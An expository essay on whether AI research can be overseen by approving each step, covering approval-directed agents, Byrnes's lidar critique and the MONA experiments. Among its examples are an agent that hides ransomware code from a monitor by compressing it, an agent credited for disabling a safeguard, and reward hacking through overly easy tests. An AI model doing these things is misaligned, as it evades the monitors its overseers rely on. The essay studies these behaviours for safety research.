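# Can novel scientific discovery proceed through research steps that humans approve one at a time?

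## What it means to approve research one step at a time

Stepwise approval is a way of controlling an AI system in which an overseer judges each step the system proposes before anyone knows how it will turn out. The overseer may be one person or a group, and may have AI help. People who work on AI safety have discussed versions of the idea since 2014, mostly as a way of getting useful work out of systems that could become more capable than the people in charge of them. Scientific research is a hard test for it. A novel discovery is a result that experts in the field did not have and could not have written down in advance. Whoever approves the steps toward one cannot know where they lead, so a discovery may be harder to break into steps that anyone can judge than a task like booking a restaurant table.

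### Why anyone would want this

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward whatever earned more of it. In outcome-based training, the reward depends only on the final result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of ways AI systems earn rewards they should not, notes that this leaves the steps in between unconstrained. An agent may, for example, call a search tool and then guess the answer anyway.

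That shortcut is fairly harmless, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse hypothetical one. Developers train an agent to make money by using a computer, and it discovers that it can do this by sending ransomware emails. A basic monitor scans outgoing code and catches the emails. But if the developers then add the monitor's verdict to the reward and keep training for results, they may teach the agent to hide the malicious code from the monitor by compressing it.

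The example is hypothetical, but the problem is general. When a very capable agent does something no human understands, it may have found a good strategy that people missed or a bad one that happens to score well, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. Correcting the reward after each bad surprise works only if somebody notices the surprise. Stepwise approval avoids the problem by limiting the agent to strategies the overseer can understand, but this also rules out excellent strategies that nobody can understand.

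### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) sets out the proposal using a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur pursues no other goal. Christiano acknowledged that this limits the quality of Arthur's decisions to the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. If Arthur plays chess, for example, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when Hugh is wrong.

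Christiano thought the ceiling was higher than it sounds, for several reasons. Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so Arthur can predict what Hugh would say after far more thought than any real decision could get, with computers and assistants to help. Hugh can also rate smaller steps, judging which lines of play Arthur should explore and letting the final move follow from that. And one approved system can help oversee a stronger successor. Mistakes should also be mild. If Hugh rates carelessly, the result is a listless agent, whereas a goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its owners and hide the fact. Christiano called himself "cautiously optimistic", but the first worry he listed was whether an agent guided by approval would be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer.

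Eight years later, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought turned the idea into a programme for building AI products. Their *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) places AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise the whole system for its final results. At the other, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. They point out that engineers had no track record for the James Webb Space Telescope, but expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood modules.

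Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for supervising a system's process rather than its outcomes. First, some tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research, have no outcomes to train on, or have them only decades too late. Second, any measure of outcomes is a stand-in for what people want, and corrupting the measure will eventually be easier for a clever enough system than doing the work. They concede that end-to-end optimisation almost always does better on any single metric, and that it had already beaten more structured systems in computer vision and language. Their examples rely on methods that already exist, such as archaeologists' dating of stone tools by the sediment around them. This matters for science because the case for supervising process is easiest to make where somebody knows what a good process looks like, and researchers at the edge of a field may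 not.

### Approval before acting and approval in training

Step-by-step approval can refer to two arrangements, which people often confuse even though either can exist without the other. In approval at the time of action, a human must approve a step before the system carries it out. In approval in training, developers reward the AI for steps an overseer judges good, and never for how those steps turned out. MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, is an example. After such training, the system may act with nobody watching.

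Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023) describes a scheme that trains an AI on human judgements of its proposed steps without requiring a human to approve every step. For a small fraction of proposals, the developers freeze the AI, judge how sensible the step looks without carrying it out, and train the AI on that judgement. The rest of the time, the AI proceeds without review. It may even think for five hours in ways no human can read, as long as it has no contact with the outside world during that time, since the overseer judges only the resulting proposal. Conversely, a company could train a system purely on outcomes and then require a human to approve every action. The human would block some steps but wouldn't change the habits the system learned in training.

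Evidence about one arrangement therefore may not apply to the other. If scientists vet every experiment an AI suggests and a discovery follows, we know the vetting did not prevent that discovery, but we don't know whether an AI trained only on approval would have thought of the experiments.

The rule "never for how they turned out" still lets the overseer look at everything that has happened so far before judging the next step, as Rohin Shah explains in the discussion under a post on MONA by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah. It forbids going back to raise Monday's score because of Friday's result. Christiano's original version was looser on this point and listed the benefit of hindsight among the resources a hypothetical Hugh might use.

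### An odd control reading

Suppose a biologist is testing a drug on cells. She leaves some dishes untreated as controls, so nothing should happen in them. One control gives a reading well above the others, and she asks the head of the laboratory for a week to find out why.

This is an exploratory step: she would take it for what it may reveal, with no assurance that it advances the project. Its worth lies in the value of information, which is how much better later decisions are likely to be because of what the step reveals. In symbols, if $x$ is what the laboratory learns, $d$ a later decision and $u(d)$ how well that decision works out, the value is

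$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_d \mathbb{E}[u(d)\mid x]\Big]-\max_d \mathbb{E}[u(d)].$$

The left-hand term is the value the laboratory can expect if it learns before choosing, and the right-hand term is the value if it chooses now. The difference is zero if the laboratory would make the same choice whatever it learned.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the reading comes from a real and unknown effect, and a 90% chance that it comes from a dirty reagent. Redirecting the project toward the effect would gain the equivalent of 40 weeks' progress if the effect is real and waste 10 weeks if it is not. Without more information, redirecting would lose an expected 5 weeks (0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 10 = −5), so the laboratory would carry on as before, for a gain of zero. If a one-week follow-up would show which explanation is right, the laboratory could redirect only when the effect is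 real. Its expected gain would then be 4 weeks (0.1 × 40), or 3 after subtracting the week spent on the follow-up.

The head of the laboratory could judge this request by whether the work will succeed or by whether it is a reasonable bet. The request fails the first test, because nine times out of ten the effect turns out to come from a dirty reagent. If it is a reasonable bet, approving it is the right decision even in the nine cases where nothing turns up. In the tenth case, the importance of the effect may not be clear for years, after many further steps that nobody has yet thought of. The request can still be a reasonable bet today, because that requires only a good reason to expect that the week will be informative.

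A puzzle in Christiano's essay shows why the choice of standard matters for an AI. Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives a rating of 1 to whatever action is in fact best and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, since driving is 99% likely to be the best action. Hugh can fix this by giving the top rating to the action that is best *ex ante*, based on what Arthur could know, or by making the penalty for a collapse much larger than the penalty for caution. In the biologist's case, the original rating would make an agent too timid. Ignoring the reading is 90% likely to be best in hindsight, so an agent that expected this rating would never follow up anything odd.

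The "reasonable bet" calculation depends on the 10% estimate. If the head of the laboratory puts the chance at 2%, the information is worth 0.8 of a week, which is less than the time the step would take, so the request fails. The biologist may be able to raise that estimate by showing the same blip on two earlier dates in her notebook. Her step is then legible, meaning that the overseer can follow and check the reasons for it. Or she may just have a feel for these cells after four years of growing them. In that case the step may be equally good, but the overseer has little except her track record to judge it by.

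If the week leads to a finding, other laboratories will have to trust her records or repeat the work. A mathematician's formal proof is easier to confirm because a computer can verify it line by line. The proof is a checkable result, meaning a final product that people can verify without trusting how anyone reached it. When results are checkable, rewarding an AI for outcomes is less likely to reward a fake, though the steps along the way can still do harm.

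### How much one approval covers

Step size is the amount of work a single approval covers. It could be one pipette transfer, a week of a biologist's work, or a five-year programme, and the choice changes what the overseer can judge.

The best numbers on step-by-step approval come from programming. Claude Code, an AI agent made by the company Anthropic, used to ask its users by default before running individual commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of those requests. Most were probably routine, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. In a more telling controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more requests. An automated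 check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making that check the default in place of human approval.

Users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* (2026) explains that the option to approve a plan up front exists because people most want to exercise judgement over overall strategy. The figures show where people pay attention, but not that the rejected plans were bad. They also concern approval at the time of action, so they are not evidence about training.

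A step can also be too large. An overseer who approves a five-year programme all at once leaves hundreds of choices unjudged. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For the biologist, that is probably about a week of work, because nobody could tell from a single pipette transfer whether the follow-up was worth doing.

### The disagreement

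*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a theory paper on AI agents, gives an exact condition for when rewarding steps leads to the same outcome as rewarding results. Maximising the total score an agent can expect from a given step onward is certain to preserve the best outcome only if the steps with the highest totals are always among those that lead to it. The overseer can misjudge how much better one step is than another, as long as the best step ranks highest. Ranking a worse step above it is enough to lose the best outcome, and a tie between them may be. A score based only on the latest record is especially prone to misranking steps, since it can leave out earlier evidence, such as those two old blips in the notebook.

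Critics say the ranking fails for discovery. A breakthrough takes many exploratory choices, and the value of an early one may become clear only after the last. Whoever makes those choices has built up months of context that the overseer lacks. The overseer can reject silly steps but may be unable to pick the one that matters from a thousand that look sensible. An AI trained on such judgements learns to propose what looks sensible, and Byrnes suspects that it might never achieve anything significant. Explanations help only as far as the overseer can understand them. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano himself gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument no human can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse, which usually means "permanently foreclosing some large space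 of possible things" the AI could do.

Defenders answer that human science already proceeds by steps that seemed reasonable at the time. Heads of laboratories approve experiments whose results they cannot foresee, because they are judging whether the experiments are worth trying. Evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with one, so overseers can approve ideas they would never have had, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that an AI could devise novel strategies and explain to people why they would work. For a step that matters, overseers can commission thousands of hours of study or open a prediction market before deciding. One wrong approval does not ruin a project, since overseers judge the next step in light of what the last one revealed. This approach does exclude plans that work for reasons nobody can follow even after an explanation, but defenders would rather forgo such plans when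 the AI is far more capable than any human.

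## The lidar project: the argument that approved steps do not add up to discovery

Steven Byrnes argues against stepwise approval in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* with an imagined engineering project. Developers ask an AI to find a way to make cheaper automobile lidar, the laser sensor a car uses to measure its distance from surrounding objects. His doubts about what such an AI could achieve apply even if the training works exactly as its designers intend.

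### An AI that cares only about the next audit

The AI thinks for a while and prints its first step, which is to list the technical approaches to lidar and the parts each one needs. It thinks again and prints a smaller step within that one, which is to search every paper and patent on automobile lidar and sort them by approach. The project continues through many numbered sub-steps. The developers occasionally audit a proposal before the AI acts on it, and training adjusts only the thinking the AI has done since its previous step.

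Later results never affect the AI's score, so training gives it reason to care only about how its next proposal would look in an audit, not about whether anyone ever builds a cheaper sensor. Byrnes thinks this makes it different from the many employees who don't care whether their company succeeds, because even a lazy employee knows that he will see his boss next week and that people may answer his emails. He compares the AI to someone who believes, whenever he finishes an email, that the world will end just before he presses Send, and that his boss will then send him to heaven or hell depending on how sensible the email looked. He presses Send, the world carries on, and he believes the same thing about the next email.

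If the auditor can tell which proposals will help the project, an AI that optimizes for high scores will make helpful ones. Byrnes's objections are all reasons to think the auditor can't tell.

### One useful proposal in a million

Byrnes switches from lidar to aircraft to illustrate the auditor's problem. An AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This could be an excellent question, but to know that, the auditor would have to understand metallurgy and this particular aeroplane, including whatever the AI noticed weeks ago that made it worry about bolts. She lacks that context because she hasn't been doing the project. Byrnes expects the work to go worse than if she had done it all herself, unless each audit involves redoing much of the project up to that point.

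The auditor must do more than recognise the question as reasonable. Byrnes imagines 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar-looking proposals, of which only this one moves the project forward, and says that the auditor must be able in principle to pick it out. This is necessary because the AI is indifferent to the project. Even a superb auditor, who gave top marks to 99% of useful proposals and only 1% of useless ones, would give top marks to about 10,000 useless proposals in the set of a million. An AI that wants only top marks has no reason to prefer the useful proposal to those. A human engineer who wanted the aeroplane to fly would choose the useful one unprompted, and his boss would only have to avoid vetoing it. The objection is therefore much stronger against approval in training than against a human sign-off on the work of an AI that already wants the project to succeed.

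Defenders usually answer that judging is easier than generating. This is plainly true of some finished products, such as proofs, which many people can check but could never have found. But the auditor has to judge a step whose value depends on what comes after it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this difficulty in an earlier debate with Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind MONA. Ngo argued that when an agent finds a really new strategy, people can recognise a good outcome but don't know what each action along the way is worth. Shah replied that an overseer who works slowly and has AI help could be more capable than the agent she trains. The agent could then find strategies that were new to everybody, as long as the overseer would have reached them herself given enough time. This limit is well above what she knows today, but it still rules out strategies she could never reach.

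Shah gave more practical answers in the discussion of MONA, which he confirmed is the same idea as the scheme Byrnes had described. Asked how it would work for an AI that uses a computer, he imagined an overseer who carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link that leads to the wrong page. At the next step she can see this in the history, so she approves going back. Shah would also let her see the immediate result of each click before scoring it, and he suggested larger steps of perhaps a hundred clicks each. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, and declined to guess how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

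Larger steps do make Byrnes's million proposals easier to tell apart. "Find out whether these bolts can take the load, starting with the supplier" is easier to judge than a bare question about tempering because it includes some context. An AI built on a language model has also learned from human writing what engineers tend to ask, so it doesn't choose at random among proposals that look alike. Long training for high scores might gradually remove that tendency. Byrnes's argument assumes an AI that learns mainly by reinforcement, much as he thinks human brains do, and he warns that it may not apply to language models. He thought requiring approval might have no disadvantage at all with the AIs of 2023, and he worried that good counter-arguments existed and that he had not looked hard enough for them.

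Shah's restaurant is an easy case, though, because the wrong page is obvious at once. But the supplier's answer about tempering will look the same whether or not the question mattered. If the history doesn't show that a step was wasted, the next audit can't correct for it.

### Judges who each see one piece

Nobody has run the lidar project, but Ought (2020) tested how well people can judge an argument when each sees only a piece of it. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% confident was true, or at least 90% confident was false. The expert then broke the case for the claim into smaller claims and backed each with short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review estimated how likely individual steps were to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the argument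 passed only if every step passed.

The researchers collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. When the researchers split each case into steps, averaging about four, the combined verdicts passed only one of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. A simpler version, in which judges saw the main claim and a few quotations in one step, did about as well. The researchers had chosen the pass marks after seeing the data, to keep false claims out, and other pass marks gave quite different results. One setting passed half of the true claims, but 40% of the claims it passed were false.

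Some of the errors look much like the problem with the bolts. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the evidence that they were adults was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could convey it. True claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer might spend two paragraphs making a film sound innovative without calling it that, so no extract would support the claim as strongly as the whole review did. The experts who built the arguments also made mistakes, which contributed substantially to eight of the 12 wrongful rejections that Ought examined under one of the settings.

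In a harsher test in late 2018, the same organisation had asked 103 volunteer programmers to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each worked for ten minutes from the notes and code so far, then handed over to someone who had never seen the problem. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. On one puzzle, 41 people in a row worked around a single faulty line of code that none of them had time to find. A participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The volunteers made progress when someone had left a job that the next person could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

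Neither experiment is a fair test of the auditor in Byrnes's story. She could read the full history, ask questions and take days over a decision, whereas the film judges saw a few hundred characters and the programmers had ten minutes. The relay organisers also made no careful comparison with people working alone, and they divided their volunteers among too many puzzles. But the experiments show how quickly judgement suffers when context is missing, even on problems far simpler than an aeroplane. They also support the advice to use large steps. An overseer can judge a self-contained job like the one in the relay, but somebody who understands the whole problem has to define that job first.

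### Whether the AI needs to know

In step 19.57.3.2 of the lidar project, the AI reports that it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and asks to spend $225 on the American national standard on laser safety. Byrnes asks how the auditor could tell whether the AI is really unsure. It may already know the answer from something else it has read. Training rewards it for a request that scores well, and an honest request might not score best. The auditor can check whether she herself would be unsure, but that doesn't show whether the AI is.

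The difference matters because the value of information depends on the beliefs of whoever will make the later decision. Suppose that designing for the wrong limit would mean four weeks of rework. If the auditor gives the AI's working figure a 50% chance of being right, she will expect the standard to save two weeks on average (0.5 × 4). If the AI is 99% sure of the figure, the expected saving is only 0.04 weeks (0.01 × 4), or less than two working hours. The auditor can also undervalue the standard, if she has read a clear summary and feels 99% sure while the AI has found a later amendment that makes it only 50% sure. She would then see a step with an expected saving of two weeks as a waste of money.

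Byrnes concludes that approval can only teach an AI to ask for the information auditors think an AI might need, not the information it actually needs. His argument assumes that the auditor can't yet check the AI's uncertainty directly, though interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, might one day make that possible.

Access to the history partly answers this. An AI that has found an amendment can quote it, which gives the auditor the same reason for doubt. The auditor also has good reason to approve the purchase, because $225 is little to spend for even a modest chance of saving two weeks. She could also approve a larger step, such as "establish the legal limit for our pulses", and let the AI decide which documents to buy.

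Byrnes's own account of the training provides a further reply. The AI may use a stored copy of the internet while it prepares a proposal, and it scores higher for better thinking. He points out that this rewards the AI for noticing what confuses it and working on that. If the laser standard were in the stored copy, an AI trained on approval would have good reason to read it. The objection therefore applies only to information that the AI has to act in the world to get. Getting such information may be a small part of a lidar designer's job, but it is most of an experimental scientist's, because results such as an odd reading from a control dish can't be looked up.

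Heads of laboratories can't see inside their researchers' minds either, yet they approve requests for information all the time. They can rely on the fact that a researcher who spends a week finding out something she already knew loses a week of her own career, whereas the AI in Byrnes's story loses nothing by requesting information it already has.

### Reasons the auditor cannot follow

Sometimes the AI will have a good reason that it can't explain, as with move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played for reasons human experts could not see. Byrnes argues that requiring approval rules out actions based on an understanding of the world that the supervisor lacks. Long audits with AI help would let through more of these actions, but not all of them.

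Paul Christiano's particle accelerator, the design that no human physicist can understand, raises the same problem on a larger scale. People who refuse it also give up whatever they might have learned by using it. In the interview where he gave the example, Christiano thought competition would make such refusals hard to sustain, because people who insist on understanding everything fall behind people who don't.

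Christiano proposed strengthening the overseer with help from the AI she is training. She starts out smarter than the AI. As it improves, she uses several copies of it as assistants, and by the end they do nearly all of the judging. The physicist evaluating the accelerator would then have a staff of AIs to break down the argument and explain each part. But this help can also produce a verdict without an explanation. A prediction market might forecast that the accelerator will work without showing why, and the MONA paper accepts that people who rely on such a market need not understand the strategy. The physicist would then get the accelerator without the understanding that was the reason for approving steps in the first place.

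Byrnes has never believed in this remedy, called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he predicts that AIs built this way would be too weak to matter much. He gives the example of an AI inventing nanotechnology that is considering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer has no idea what the words mean, so she can't rate the plan. She also couldn't make enough judgements. A person considers several plans a second, and Byrnes estimates that a useful amount of AI labour would require billions or trillions of judgements, so a trained imitation of the overseer would have to make them. The imitation would know no more than she does, and it might make mistakes she wouldn't.

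One commenter argued that an overseer can learn the unfamiliar concepts in an AI's plan, because the AI had to learn them too. Either a phrase is nonsense and the overseer should reject the plan, or the AI built it out of other concepts, some of which should be closer to what she knows. Developers could reward the AI for explanations that a simulated overseer understands well enough to rerun the experiments. This approach assumes the overseer can be taught what she needs to understand each step, which seems right for much of physics, since students learn it this way. But teaching her could take years for an idea several layers beyond current knowledge. The approach also doesn't help when the AI has only a well-trained hunch and no explanation to give.

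The need for explanations also varies by field. Another commenter wondered whether people like the mathematicians John von Neumann and Terence Tao choose mathematics over philosophy and long-term strategy because others can check their work more easily. Byrnes thought this was part of the reason, but that such people also enjoy thinking about numbers. If the commenter is partly right, dependence on other people's approval already affects which problems the cleverest humans work on.

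Byrnes still thinks approval could be useful in another form. Someone who admires an honest friend will tend to recoil from a plan to deceive that friend as soon as it occurs to him, because he imagines the friend's reaction. The person he admires doesn't have to understand his work. For example, a string theorist might try to behave in ways Jesus would approve of. An AI with a motive like this would care what people thought of its conduct and could judge the physics for itself. That would avoid the problem of illegible steps, but only because overseers would no longer approve research steps. Byrnes doesn't know whether anyone could build such an AI. When a commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good, Byrnes replied that he was not yet offering a plan.

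### Flashes of insight or a search with a goal

These objections reflect an older disagreement about what scientific thinking consists of. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for his pessimism about advanced AI, argued about it in a late 2021 conversation published in 2022. Ngo described two pictures of discovery. In one, scientists pursue a goal throughout, and it governs which hypotheses they form and how they test them. In the other, discovery depends on flashes of insight, which come from a kind of pattern-matching that has little to do with the insights' effects on the world.

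Stepwise approval looks much more promising if discovery comes from flashes of insight, because the AI could supply the insights while the overseer supplies the direction. Ngo compared this to a coach who tells a player what to practise, while the player builds nearly all of the skill by practising. But if a goal has to guide the thinking at every point, an AI that cares only about its next audit lacks the goal it most needs.

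Yudkowsky had no doubt that the goal-directed picture was true. He said that people who have flashes of insight have not chosen at random where to look, and that even seemingly pure intuition is "trained by past success and failure". Ngo agreed that this was probably right about humans, but wondered whether it was only because evolution had never optimised them for science.

Yudkowsky's remark about intuition raises a serious problem for approval in training, which keeps the AI from learning those lessons of success and failure directly. The AI can still learn them indirectly, because the overseer learns from failed experiments and scores later proposals accordingly, and language models train on text full of other people's results. Whether this is enough to build a scientist's intuition is an open question.

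The two also disagreed about how deep the thinking has to be. Yudkowsky believed that science takes many shallow steps, a lot of medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and that it fails if any kind is missing. Depth, for him, meant things like dropping the assumptions behind one's earlier questions or inventing a new way to represent a problem. He thought whole institutions turned out scientific-sounding papers that never added up to progress. An overseer who mistook such work for science would train an AI to produce more of it.

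He could not quite rule out a scientist who has "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute" instead of one deep thought an hour. Christiano's interview contains a similar idea, that a mind no cleverer than a crow, but designed for science, might easily beat humans at it. This would make stepwise approval more feasible, because an overseer can follow small, ordinary steps, although she could not read 10,000 of them a minute.

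Ngo then predicted that mathematics resembles Go "and therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was shallower than science, but pointed out that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved famous open conjectures, so Ngo was right to expect mathematics to be within reach. It is harder to tell whether he was right that it can be done shallowly. Yudkowsky had said that if an AI learned to write correct science papers, he would suspect that all its shallow learning had added up to something deep. On that view, success can't settle the question, because both men expected some AI to succeed eventually.

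In 2024, AI safety researchers Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett gave the most careful defence of the goal-directed picture. They considered projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody can write out the steps of such a project in advance, so people can specify it only by its outcome. The project will also run into many kinds of unforeseen obstacles. An AI can't store a solution to every possible obstacle, so it has to work out solutions as obstacles arise, and the only test of a solution is whether it still leads to the outcome. Gillen and Barnett conclude that an AI able to do this will behave, at least approximately, as if pursuing the outcome.

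They state the idea using mutual information, written MI, which measures how much one thing tells you about another. For a goal $g$ that concerns only outcomes,

$$\mathrm{MI}(a_{0..t};\,g \mid s_{t..t+k}) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $a_{0..t}$ are the AI's early actions, $s_{t..t+k}$ is the later state of the world, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. Once you know how the world turned out, the actions tell you almost nothing more about whether the AI met its goal. A rule of conduct $c$, such as "always act kindly", works the other way round:

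$$\mathrm{MI}(s_{t..t+k};\,c \mid a_{0..t},\,s_{0..t}) \le \epsilon.$$

Once you know what the AI did and the situation at the time, you can learn almost nothing more from later events about whether it kept the rule.

An overseer bases her score on a forecast of the outcome, though the score itself depends only on the proposal and the history, as a rule of conduct would. Such scores look like the wrong thing to train an AI on if it needs a goal about outcomes to get past unforeseen obstacles. But the overseer has that goal in mind when she scores the proposal. Gillen and Barnett give good reasons to think that something in the arrangement must be guided by the outcome, but it doesn't follow that it has to be the AI.

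They do argue that human steering would make the work much slower. A person who decides what the AI should learn next has to understand both the research problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities, and the usefulness of some skills becomes clear only in hindsight. If she approves whatever the AI asks to learn, the AI is directing itself. They accept that for some tasks the delay is worthwhile.

One of their historical examples is rather encouraging for overseers. Biologists had noticed that some squid have unusually large nerve fibres. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley realised that they could put electrodes inside one and measure the voltage across its membrane, which led them to the mechanism behind nerve signals. Any laboratory head who knew how large the fibres were could have seen why the experiment was worth trying. However, this short summary leaves out everything that looked pointless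 at the time.

### How refusals add up

Even a good overseer will sometimes refuse a step that the discovery needed. If she wrongly refuses a share $q$ of good steps, and a discovery takes $n$ of them in a row, the chance that she approves them all is $(1-q)^n$. With $q$ at 10% and 20 steps, that chance is about 12%. Ought's film judges passed 10 of 24 true claims over about four steps each, so they refused roughly 19% of good steps if the errors were independent. At that rate, the chance of approving all 20 steps would be less than 2%.

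The AI is much more likely to get every step approved if it can ask again after a refusal. If it can ask twice more, a step is lost only when the overseer refuses it three times. If the refusals are independent, the chance of that is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and all 20 steps are approved about 98% of the time. But they may not be independent. Some refusals are flukes, caused by a tired overseer or a badly worded proposal, while others have a cause that will still be there each time the AI asks. The table shows how the chance of getting every step approved depends on the proportion of each kind, for 20 steps and a 10% refusal rate. It assumes that a fluke has a 10% chance of recurring each time the AI asks again.

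| Hearings for each step | Share of refusals that every hearing repeats | Chance that the chain survives |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 12% |
| Two | None | 82% |
| Three | None | 98% |
| Three | One in ten | 80% |
| Three | Half | 35% |
| Three | All | 12% |

Byrnes's objections all describe refusals that a new auditor would repeat. An auditor who also lacks the project's context will make the same mistake about the bolts, and one who doesn't know the physics will reject the same accelerator. Asking again helps only if something has changed. For example, the new auditor may have read the notebooks, or the AI may have run a small test or found a better explanation.

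Approval in training already provides a sort of re-hearing, because the AI receives scores on many similar proposals. Over a long training run, chance errors in the scores largely cancel out, but a consistent bias against one kind of proposal doesn't. The AI learns to stop making proposals of that kind, and then nobody sees them refused.

Letting the AI resubmit refused steps also makes harmful ones more likely to be approved. An overseer who approves 10% of harmful proposals on each request will approve 27% of them if the AI may ask three times and needs only one yes. Larger steps don't have this drawback. If five large steps replace the 20 small ones and she still wrongly refuses 10%, all five will be approved 59% of the time, though she may well make more mistakes when judging larger steps.

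The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that only one route leads to the discovery. If there were ten routes, each with a 12% chance of surviving, at least one would survive about 73% of the time, provided that refusals on different routes were unrelated. If all ten depend on the same strange-looking idea, and overseers consistently refuse it, ten routes are no better than one.

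## Training AI on approved steps: the MONA experiments, move 37 and mathematics models

The lidar project is imaginary, but researchers have trained real AI systems on approved steps, only on small tasks so far. The most direct test used MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. MONA adjusts each of the agent's actions without regard to what happens later (the "myopic optimization") and relies on an overseer to look ahead when judging them (the "non-myopic approval").

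### What the agent learns to maximise

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions for everything they lead to. Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$, $a$ an action available there, and $r(s_i,a)$ the reward that the action earns at once. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training looks for a policy that chooses

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tau}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big).$$

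The symbol $\arg\max_a$ means the action that makes the expression in brackets largest. The sum adds up the rewards from the next step to the last one, $T$. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Because the outcome is uncertain, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tau}$ takes an average over the possibilities, given the agent's policy, $\pi$, and the way the world responds, $\tau$.

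The sum is what gives an early step credit for a late success, so it matters a great deal for discovery. It also gives an agent credit for disabling a safeguard at step 3 if that pays off at step 9. MONA removes the sum and puts the overseer's forecast in its place:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, for example for code that runs, and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the outlook for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer predicts that each step will help. MONA removes only the agent's reason to set up a later deception, so the agent still has a reason to make its current proposal look better than it is.

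An intermediate version lets the agent learn from what really happens for a while before the forecast takes over:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tau}\Big[\,r^A_{i+M+1}+\sum_{k=0}^{M}\gamma^{k}\,r^I_{i+k}\Big].$$

Training searches for the policy that maximizes this total. The subscripts show the step each reward or approval belongs to. $M$ sets how many steps ahead real rewards are counted, up to step $i+M$, and the overseer's approval of the following step stands in for everything after that. Raising $M$ usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more opportunity to cheat, although Farquhar and colleagues constructed a case in which optimizing two steps ahead gives a worse result than optimizing one step ahead.

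Two proofs in the MONA paper concern how well a MONA agent could perform. If the approval equals the total reward that an ideal agent would go on to collect, the MONA agent performs as well as any agent could. If the approval equals what a human expert would go on to collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It is not limited to copying the expert and may do better, because it picks the best available step at points where the expert might not.

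The second proof is less encouraging for discoveries that need two unusual steps in a row. Suppose a strange way of staining cells would be worth 10 weeks' progress if somebody then analysed the images in an equally strange way, and nothing otherwise. The usual stain is worth 3 weeks. The expert would never think of the analysis, so a forecast of what she would achieve gives the strange stain a value of 0, and the agent learns to use the usual one. If the strange images already existed, the agent might suggest the analysis and she might see the point. An overseer who expected this would value the stain at 10, but she would have to expect it before anyone had described the analysis to her.

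### Three tasks with a way to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which reward hacking requires a combination of at least two steps. On each task, they trained some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA. In the main comparisons, both kinds of agent received the same rewards, and the only difference was whether training gave earlier steps credit for later rewards.

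In the test-driven development task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a simple programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. A second model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. It could therefore cheat by writing correct tests that were too easy. For example, if the program had to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, all ten tests could use isosceles triangles, and a program that always answers "True" would pass.

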